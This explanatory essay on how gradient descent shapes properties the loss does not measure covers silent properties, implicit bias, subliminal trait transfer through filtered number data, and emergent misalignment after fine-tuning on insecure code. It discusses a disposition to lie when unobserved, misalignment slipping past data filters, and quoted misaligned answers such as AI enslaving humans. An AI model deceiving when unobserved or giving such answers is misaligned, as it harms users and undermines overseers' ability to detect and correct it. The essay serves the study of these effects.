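# Can gradient descent shape internal properties that never show up in the loss?

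## What does it mean for a property to be absent from the loss?

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph or text is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The intermediate results are called activations, and the final ones are the network's outputs. Developers choose how to measure, as a single number called the loss, how far the outputs fall short on a set of training examples. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the loss.

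In most training, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, apart from an occasional penalty on the weights. But training also gives the network internal structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces, though no engineer wrote any of the detectors. Some of what people want to know about an AI system concerns its internal properties, such as whether it would lie if nobody were checking. Whether gradient descent can shape these properties depends a good deal on what we mean when we say the loss does not measure them.

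### How training works

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. A gradient step subtracts a small multiple of this list from the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. For small steps, no direction lowers the loss faster than the one opposite the gradient. Training repeats the step many times, normally on a fresh batch of examples each time.

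Language models are trained in several stages, which differ in which outputs count toward the loss. In pretraining, the outputs at every position in the text count. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. That loss is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

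*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that fine-tuning keeps this loss but changes the data. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and they usually compute the loss only on the response tokens. A pretrained model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, whereas a fine-tuned model answers it.

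In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response and a scorer gives it a reward, usually a single number. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. Gradient steps then make high-reward responses more probable, so the reward acts as a loss with the sign reversed. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This penalty compares the two models' output probabilities, so it also depends only on outputs.

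### Three internal properties

An internal property is anything about a network that one can compute from its weights or activations. This definition is broad, and three examples illustrate its range.

The first example is a direction that tracks sentiment. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) define a feature as the component of such a point along a fixed direction. Its value is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports one direction, across a range of models, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. Removing it from a model's activations eliminated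 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. One direction is enough for this example, though it may not capture sentiment fully. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for further structure that varies with how the text uses the sentiment.

The second property is the relative size of two layers, for example the sum of the squared weights in one divided by the same sum in the next.

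The third is a disposition to lie when unobserved. It is a property of the weights because they determine what the network would output on any input, including inputs it never gets. The condition "when unobserved" is plausible. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

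Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a small model that predicts the feature's value from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

### Three kinds of absence

No loss function in ordinary use has a term for any of these three properties. All the same, they are absent from the loss in quite different senses, and a network with only three weights is enough to show how. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, one hidden unit and one output:

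$$h = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2, \qquad y = b\,h$$

Suppose the only training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a correct answer of 4. The loss is $(y - 4)^2$, which here equals $(a_1 b - 4)^2$. All three weights start at 1, so the first output is 1 and the first loss is 9.

**The loss has no term for the property, but the property affects scored outputs.** The expression $(y-4)^2$ doesn't include the hidden unit or how strongly it responds to $x_1$. But that response affects $y$, so the gradient entries for $a_1$ and $b$ are nonzero (both are −6). One step of size 0.1 takes both weights to 1.6 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps settle at $a_1 = b = 2$. The same is true of the sentiment direction. No term rewards a language model for representing sentiment, but a model that tracks whether a review is positive or negative will better predict the reviewer's closing words, which the loss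 does score. Gradient descent can clearly shape properties of this kind, since nearly everything useful inside a network developed without its own term in the loss.

**The property affects only outputs that training never scores.** We call such a property untested. In the small network, the response to the second input is $a_2 b$, and the only training example has $x_2 = 0$. The gradient entry for $a_2$ is therefore zero, and $a_2$ stays at 1. But the response still doubles from 1 to 2, because $b$ doubles to fit the other input. If $a_2$ starts at −1 instead, the loss takes the same values at every step, but the response to the second input ends at −2. So training can change an untested property, by an amount that depends on the gradient overlap (the inner product of the property's gradient with that of the loss), but no error signal corrects the result if it is wrong.

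A disposition to lie when unobserved is untested if every scored response comes from a situation that the model represents as observed. Whether that holds depends on the training data as much as on the model. One example with $x_2 = 1$ would bring $a_2$ into the loss, and one scored conversation that the model represents as unobserved would begin to do the same for the disposition. A property can also be untested because the loss leaves out some of the model's outputs. During fine-tuning, for instance, the model still predicts the tokens of the user's question, but the loss excludes those predictions.

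**A silent property can vary while every output stays the same.** For example, doubling both first-layer weights and halving $b$ changes the relative size of the two layers by a factor of 16, but leaves the output unchanged for every possible pair of inputs, including pairs never used in training.

| Network | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b$ | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
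| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

More data would separate A from B, but no amount of data would separate A from C. Fitting the data therefore doesn't favor any particular value of a silent property, so whatever determines that value has to come from elsewhere in the training procedure. One possible source is an explicit penalty. Developers often add a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, and that sum is 9 for network A and 21 for network C. With the penalty, the balance between the layers is still silent because it has no effect on outputs, but it is no longer absent from the loss. The penalty doesn't separate A from B, because the sum is 9 for both.

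Silent properties also occur outside tiny linear networks. Many networks put a function called ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so the trick works there too. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that it works separately for each hidden unit, so a layer with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 scales that one can change without altering the network's outputs. According to a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have similar freedoms in their attention layers. In the simplest recurrent network that Ger and Barak analyse in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (2026), four numbers determine everything the network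 outputs, and six others, which they call "loss-invisible", have no effect on the output.

A silent property can also be more complex than a layer's size. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network, and found that the hidden activations could take almost any arrangement. As a demonstration, they chose weights that still solved the task but made the hidden activations of the training items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

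A property that doesn't affect a system's outputs can still be detected by looking inside the system. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain that respond to inputs identically at a chosen delay. On a measure of how far the units work as an integrated whole, the first scores 0.28 bits and the second zero. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay could never distinguish the two, but recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials.

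### What the loss distinguishes and what training favours

Networks A, B and C all have a loss of zero, so the loss does not distinguish them. Networks can also have the same loss when they give different answers on the scored examples. For example, if one network is off by 1 on only the first of two examples and another is off by 1 on only the second, their average errors are equal. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* by comparing outputs directly. Their "behavioral loss" averages the squared difference between two networks' outputs over the training inputs, so it is zero only if the two agree on every one of them.

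Gradient descent can tend towards one of two networks even when both have the same loss. It starts from particular weights and takes steps whose directions depend on the design of the network and on the data. The starting point and the steps can therefore determine which of the two networks it reaches, even though the loss function takes the same value at both.

Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias, or implicit regularization. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines it as a preference over solutions that comes from the training algorithm, the starting weights, the way the weights enter the formula and the path that training takes, rather than from a penalty in the loss. The definition doesn't specify how strong the preference is in a given network or which solutions it favors.

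The same distinction matters for dispositions. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever motivations lead to rewarded behaviour, and that several very different motivations could lead to the same, maximal reward. Which of them a model ends up with then depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, which include what pretraining left behind, how simple a motivation is to encode, and how much computation it takes to act on. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motivations which match in training can have radically different consequences once the model is in use. This framework sorts hypotheses and doesn't measure any prior, but its logic is right. If an honest model and a model that lies only when unobserved would receive exactly the same loss, training could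 still be more likely to produce one than the other, and the likelier one need not be the honest one. Zhao warns against reading implicit regularization as a promise of good results even on ordinary test data.

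## How can a training step change something the loss does not measure?

A gradient step changes all the weights at once, and most internal properties depend on many of the same weights as the loss. A step that lowers the loss will therefore usually change those properties too. A short calculation gives the direction and approximate size of the change.

### The first-order formula

Let $q$ be any property that one can compute from the weights and that varies smoothly with them. Its gradient, $\nabla q$, lists how fast $q$ would rise with each weight, just as $\nabla L$ does for the loss. When the weights change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, $q$ changes by about $\nabla q \cdot \Delta\theta$. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A gradient step is $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L$, so

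$$\Delta q \approx -\eta\,(\nabla q \cdot \nabla L)$$

The quantity in brackets is the gradient overlap. The property $q$ rises if the overlap is negative, falls if it is positive, and does not change if it is zero. The derivation does not require $q$ to appear in the loss.

For example, a model might have two weights, both starting at 0, with loss $L = \tfrac12 (w_1 - 1)^2$ and property $q = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$. The gradient of the loss is $(-1, 0)$ and the gradient of the property is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the overlap is −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the formula predicts that $q$ will rise by 0.3. The step takes the weights to $(0.5, 0)$, where $q$ is 0.3. Further steps bring $w_1$ to 1 and $q$ to 0.6, although the loss can be zero at any value of $q$. If the property is $w_2$ instead, its gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the overlap is zero and $w_2$ never changes.

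The formula also explains the untested response to the second input, $a_2 b$, in the three-weight network. At the start, its gradient over $(a_1, a_2, b)$ is $(0, 1, 1)$ and the gradient of the loss is $(-6, 0, -6)$. The overlap is −6, so a step of size 0.1 raises the response by 0.6. If $a_2$ starts at −1, the overlap is +6, and the same step on the same loss lowers the response by 0.6. (Quantitative geneticists use an equation of the same form to predict how selection on one trait shifts another.)

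The formula is exact in these examples but approximate in real networks. It leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step size, which is small for one short step but can matter over thousands of steps. Developers also tend to use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step separately for each weight. The change in $q$ then depends on $q$'s overlap with Adam's step, which can differ from its overlap with the raw gradient.

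The cosine between the two gradients is a useful measure of their overlap. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of a million weights have a cosine of around 0.001, positive or negative. Tiny overlaps are therefore normal, and exact zeros are unusual unless the network's design forces them, as it does for some silent properties. Tiny overlaps with random signs mostly cancel over a long training run, but they add up if the sign is the same on most steps.

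### Subliminal learning

A striking example of such a build-up comes from distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher from a language model, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it an instruction, such as to love owls. The teacher then continued sequences of numbers with text like "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded any response that broke a strict number format, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

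The students' preference for owls rose substantially. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to the accompanying press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control group trained on numbers from a teacher with no such favorite. The control matters because fine-tuning on thousands of number sequences might by itself change a model's answers about animals.

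The effect also appeared when teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers, and students picked up harmful traits as well as harmless tastes. In one experiment, the teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code and was misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on this kind of teacher's mathematical reasoning also became misaligned, though the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

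Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hints of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. They also found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano shifted a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. An ordinary hint about owls should work on both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit traits to each other even though they are different models, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved network.

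The original GPT experiments are now hard to repeat. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning service they used is no longer available, and uses Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B instead. The strength of the effect varies considerably among open models, so the 60% figure applies to one model and one set of traits.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

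Cloud and colleagues also proved that if student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses. The exception is a borderline case in which the step is at right angles to the teacher's movement. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the argument in a few lines.

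Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher has moved away from them by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Pick any input. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which each output on that input changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original outputs by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step from $\theta_0$ to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its movement is

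$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

and the inner product of the two movements is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the teacher's change has any first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates, whether or not those outputs concern owls.

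To get from weights to traits, suppose the teacher moved by one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, such as one that falls as the model names owls more often. Then $\Delta_T$ points against the gradient of $L_T$, and the student's step must also lower $L_T$ or leave it unchanged. This is the first-order formula with $q = L_T$. In general the overlap could have either sign, but the theorem shows that a shared start rules out the sign that would raise $L_T$.

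The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Real teachers and students take many steps, and both $J$ and the gradients change along the way. Zhang and Chen found that in small networks, as the teacher moved further from its starting point, the student at first learned more and then less. The theorem also fits the main experiment only loosely. A teacher that is only prompted to love owls has the same weights as the original model, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the theorem cannot explain the result. Later work on language models suggests what connects a prompt to a change in weights.

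### Removing the overlap

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where one can compute every gradient. Kitkana and Arora (2026) used this setting in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* to test whether the overlap persists beyond the first step and whether it causes the learning.

The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that stand for nothing. The teacher trained on labeled digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its three spare outputs changed too, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student began from the teacher's starting weights and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Its loss did not include the ten digit outputs, yet the student classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs,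 against about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of a digit-classification loss that was not used in training. The mean cosine between them was 0.0075, so the two gradients were nearly perpendicular. But this is still roughly four times the typical size of a cosine between random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights, and the cosine was positive on about 78% of steps. The student learned digits fastest early in training, when the cosine was highest.

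That correlation could be a coincidence, so they tested it. Whenever the training gradient had a positive component along the digit gradient, they subtracted that component before taking the step. Digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance level, while the student's progress on its actual task looked the same as without the subtraction. The formula also predicts this, because the subtraction reduces first-order progress by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between the two gradients, or about 0.006% at the mean cosine.

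This is strong evidence that the overlap carries the digit skill in this network. But the size of the drop may overstate the overlap's role, because the procedure removed only positive overlaps. The negative ones still pushed the student away from the digit task, and its digit loss rose markedly. Removing overlaps of both signs would be a cleaner test of how much they explain.

Kitkana and Arora also tried a proposed defense called liminal training, which adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs and then gradually relaxes it. This reduced the overlap during the first pass through the data, but accuracy still reached 48.97%. Removing the overlapping component worked much better, but it requires the gradient of the unwanted trait, which a developer can compute only if they already know what to look for.

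The overlap also depends on which outputs the student imitates. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, networks learned to classify both digits and clothing, and then a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the network as it was before this change and learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Zhang and Chen estimated, to first order, what share of the trouser-sandal change could be recovered from those outputs. For a small convolutional network, the share was close to zero, and the student learned none of the confusion. For a narrow fully connected network, it was about 0.11, and the student picked up 41% of the teacher's error rate. For a simulated quantum network, the figures were 0.73 and 95%. The estimates ranked the three designs in the same order as the measured transfer, and the results show that a shared start alone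 doesn't guarantee much transfer.

### How much of the network must be shared?

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same point, and the first experiments seemed to require this. The *Nature* abstract loosens the condition to base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched". *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer between different architectures in the original work succeeded only after the researchers trained the student to imitate the teacher.

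Brockers and colleagues then gave the student in the digit experiment fresh random weights, one layer at a time. With new hidden layers, the student still learned to classify digits, even with a different architecture, provided it had enough spare outputs to match. It stayed at chance with new digit outputs and did very poorly with new spare outputs. Their explanation is that the fixed spare outputs act as random measurements of the teacher's hidden activations. A student that reproduces enough of these measurements has to build similar activations, which the digit outputs it shares with the teacher can then use to classify digits.

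Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach a stricter conclusion from a derivation close to the one above. They call a shared start a strict prerequisite and identify the number of spare outputs as a bottleneck, because each noise image can pass on only as many independent signals as there are outputs to match. This limit holds for a single image and a single step, but it is looser over a whole run. Brockers and colleagues got digit accuracy as high as about 83% with one spare output and a very large number of noise images. Their students also learned with new hidden layers, so a shared start is best understood as sufficient for a favorable overlap, though other kinds of similarity can also produce one.

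The results are similar in language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran the number experiment on Pythia, a family of small models released in versions with different random starts and different orderings of the training text. For each kind of teacher-student pairing, the paper counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

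| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four results are statistically significant, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared network, but sharing one makes the effect much larger. The models in the second row shared their weights only before pretraining. Their weights had diverged by the time of the experiment, so they no longer met the theorem's condition, and most of the effect was gone. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. However, the Pythia students with the strongest cross-model results had often trained for so long that their general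 language ability had deteriorated.

### What the language-model student learns

A prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that much of this change amounts to adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a given layer. To find the vector, they averaged a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" and took the difference. Adding a fixed vector at a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's constant terms, which are weights. A prompted teacher therefore behaves roughly like a model whose weights have changed slightly, so the argument behind the theorem can apply to it.

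Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's numbers transmitted the preference when they added the vector without the instruction, but transmitted almost nothing when they removed the vector and kept the instruction. During training, the students' activations shifted in a direction closely aligned with the teacher's vector, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the students' acquired preference. The rest remains unexplained, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector accounts for everything.

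The account predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference for those whose vectors could change the original model's stated preference. They did not acquire a preference for the four whose vectors had no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when the researchers subtracted a vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

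Studies disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on the teacher's data has a small, consistent component along the vector, but that only optimizers like Adam turned it into a preference. Plain gradient descent failed because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each step. They also found no effect when they trained all the weights, only when they used LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small add-on matrices. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer in Pythia by training every weight with plain gradient descent at a higher learning rate. So neither LoRA nor an optimizer like Adam is necessary, at least in a small model. The effect may still be weaker under some training recipes, and there is good evidence that it is delicate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that in Qwen the preference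 weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) differed between fine-tuning and testing.

If gradient overlap drives the process, a student should gain whatever overlaps with the teacher's shift, including traits that nobody deliberately gave the teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for this effect. They gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities, trained students on the resulting data, and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained.

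In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, at least one such answer came from the same group as the trait, such as another shade of the same hue. The clearest case is a teacher that favored vermilion, a shade of red. By step 50, its student had raised red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion by similar amounts. By the end, the probability of answering "red" had grown by a factor of more than 50,000 relative to a control student, averaged on a logarithmic scale, while the factor for "vermilion" was about 1.2, so a test that asked only about vermilion would have found almost no effect.

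The early steps were even less specific, changing the students in largely the same way for every teacher. The original model nearly always answered "blue". At step 43, that answer had become less likely under 29 of the 30 color teachers, and most other colors had become more likely. Differences between the teachers' students developed later. The early similarity suggests that the first changes came from what the teachers' data had in common.

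### Where the trait is in the data

The numbers must contain some information about the trait. Students of owl teachers and students of control teachers began from the same weights and followed the same procedure, so the systematic difference between them must come from the numbers.

Suppose that an instruction to love owls raises the probability of some number from 10% to 11%. A reader could not detect this from a single occurrence of the number. But in 10,000 draws it will appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) generalizes this. If one scores each response by how much more probable it is under the biased teacher than under neutral teachers, the average score on the biased teacher's own responses cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the distributions differ. Small gradient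 steps can accumulate this average even if the individual responses look like noise.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the trait from the number data. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that made the data most probable. With unlimited and unfiltered data, the prompt that produced the data is in theory the unique best answer. Their search returned a readable prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. From one set of filtered numbers, it produced a description of an assistant with a profound love for cats.

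In the same experiment, the average loss on the number data was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's actual prompt. The state that makes the model praise cats therefore also makes it better at predicting those numbers, so a gradient step towards that state lowers the loss. But better predictions don't require the preference. One of the competing search methods found near-gibberish prompts that lowered the loss to 0.452, achieving about 60% of the improvement, without noticeably changing the model's animal preferences. The loss doesn't measure what the model says about cats. Training changes those statements because, in this particular network, they share mechanisms with something the loss does measure.

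Researchers have not settled which statistics carry the signal. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's responses, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These sequences retained 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments shuffled a teacher's numbers across its responses, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the order. Most of the effect then vanished in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) interprets such fragility as a sign that the network's mapping from preferences to numbers is essentially arbitrary and can be reversed only by a network with the same weights. The Pythia result suggests that, for some models, much of the mapping is simpler.

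In some forms of distillation, the loss can measure the trait more directly. The student may write the text while the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) finds that misalignment can transfer this way too, and that training on full sets of probabilities transfers more of it than training on sampled text. But a loss that compares the two models' probabilities for every token includes a term for "bear", even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from such a loss, the transfer of a preference for bears dropped sharply, so much of it had been ordinary learning from outputs that the loss scored. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

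For a student to acquire a teacher's trait, the data must contain information about the trait, and the student's gradients must turn that information into a change in the trait. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had no effect on the students trained on them. When they changed how the students trained, for instance by adjusting only the table that converts tokens into activations, some of these students began to acquire the preference. In experiments where students matched the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found that the first requirement was met earlier in pretraining than the second. Teachers made from a Pythia model only 2,000 steps into its training could already pass a preference to fully trained students. Students made from the same early model learned almost nothing, even from later teachers with a stronger preference.

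## Why does training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

Subliminal learning passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. A similar effect occurs when the data openly show one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model on such data can make it give harmful answers on topics the data never touch, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The disposition to give harmful answers elsewhere can shift a long way even though it is an untested property, since the loss scores only responses in the narrow domain.

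### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found the effect by accident. According to thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, they had trained models to write insecure code in order to see whether the models could describe their own habits. The models also described themselves as less aligned with human values, so the researchers checked whether they were. They released a preprint in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and extends the original experiment.

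The training data were 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security hole, without comment or warning. One response, for example, copies a file as the user asked and then lets everyone on the computer change it. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. The original GPT-4o gave none. Among fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The questions were chosen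 to bring out the effect, so these figures don't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### What the controls isolate

Betley and colleagues compared the models trained on insecure code with three controls. One group was trained on secure code, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. A third was trained on the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way.

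The last control is the most informative because the loss scored the same responses in both cases, but those responses gave different evidence about the assistant. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip a security hole into 80% of its code and a helpful one into 5%. Each insecure response to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 16. If the user asked for the hole, both assistants would supply it, so the response is no evidence either way. Betley and colleagues accordingly suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of the messages.

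Some evidence for this comes from prompts alone. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model eight pieces of harmful financial advice before asking it unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same advice appeared as documents. No weights changed, so the result concerns how models interpret such examples, not how training on them affects behaviour.

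Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the control with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and found that the legitimate reason did not prevent all of the change, but confined some of it to prompts like those in training. The models trained on requested insecure code still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But the rate rose to 7.1% when the question included a remark about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same remark, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

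### Features for kinds of character

According to the leading explanation, a model learns features for different kinds of writers and characters during pretraining, because tracking which kind is speaking helps it predict text. Each feature affects predictions on many topics. When the model is then fine-tuned on code that a helpful assistant would not write, strengthening a feature for malicious characters makes that code more probable, which lowers the loss. This also changes the model's answers about medicine, money and marriage, because the same feature affects them.

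Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance made it broadly misaligned, as insecure code had, whereas training it on correct advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Theirs had learned 2.1 million directions from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

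They measured how much each direction's activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate to the original model's activations to see how its answers changed. Adding any one of ten directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

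This is better evidence than a probe could give, because Wang and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect. However, it doesn't show that one feature explains all emergent misalignment. Adding the toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow domain, and it also became misaligned. This makes it less likely that the misalignment came from hidden signals in the model-written bad advice, like those in subliminal learning, because rewards carry far less information than thousands of written answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the reward strengthened something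 the model already represented.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans described another experiment, this time with no bad behaviour in the training data. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, with no mention of his name or politics. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. No single fact identifies him, so the model must have used information from pretraining to connect the facts to one character.

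### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could fit the insecure-code data just as well by learning a narrow rule, such as writing insecure code but being helpful otherwise. Evans told Qureshi that neural networks can learn rules this specific, and that nobody can fully explain why they tend not to in this case. His best guess is that pretraining makes some characters more probable than others. Characters who are bad in general are common in text, while someone who is malicious only about Python and ethical about everything else is very odd.

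A simple calculation shows how gradient descent could turn such a difference into a preference. Let $z$ be a score that determines how likely the model is to write insecure code:

$$z = s\,g + n$$

Here $g$ is the strength of a shared feature for malicious characters, and $n$ is the strength of a rule that applies only to code. The number $s$ measures how strongly pretraining has tied the feature to bad behaviour. On other topics, the score for a harmful answer is just $s\,g$. Both $g$ and $n$ start at zero, and the loss depends only on $z$.

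Each gradient step moves $g$ by $s$ times as much as $n$, because changing $g$ has $s$ times the effect on $z$. If $s = 3$ and training raises $z$ by 10, training ends at $g = 3$ and $n = 1$. This also raises the score for harmful answers on other topics by 9, although the loss never included that score. The purely narrow solution, with $g = 0$ and $n = 10$, has the same loss but is about three times as far from the starting point. If the user asks for insecure code, malice no longer makes that code more likely, so $s$ is close to zero and training barely moves $g$.

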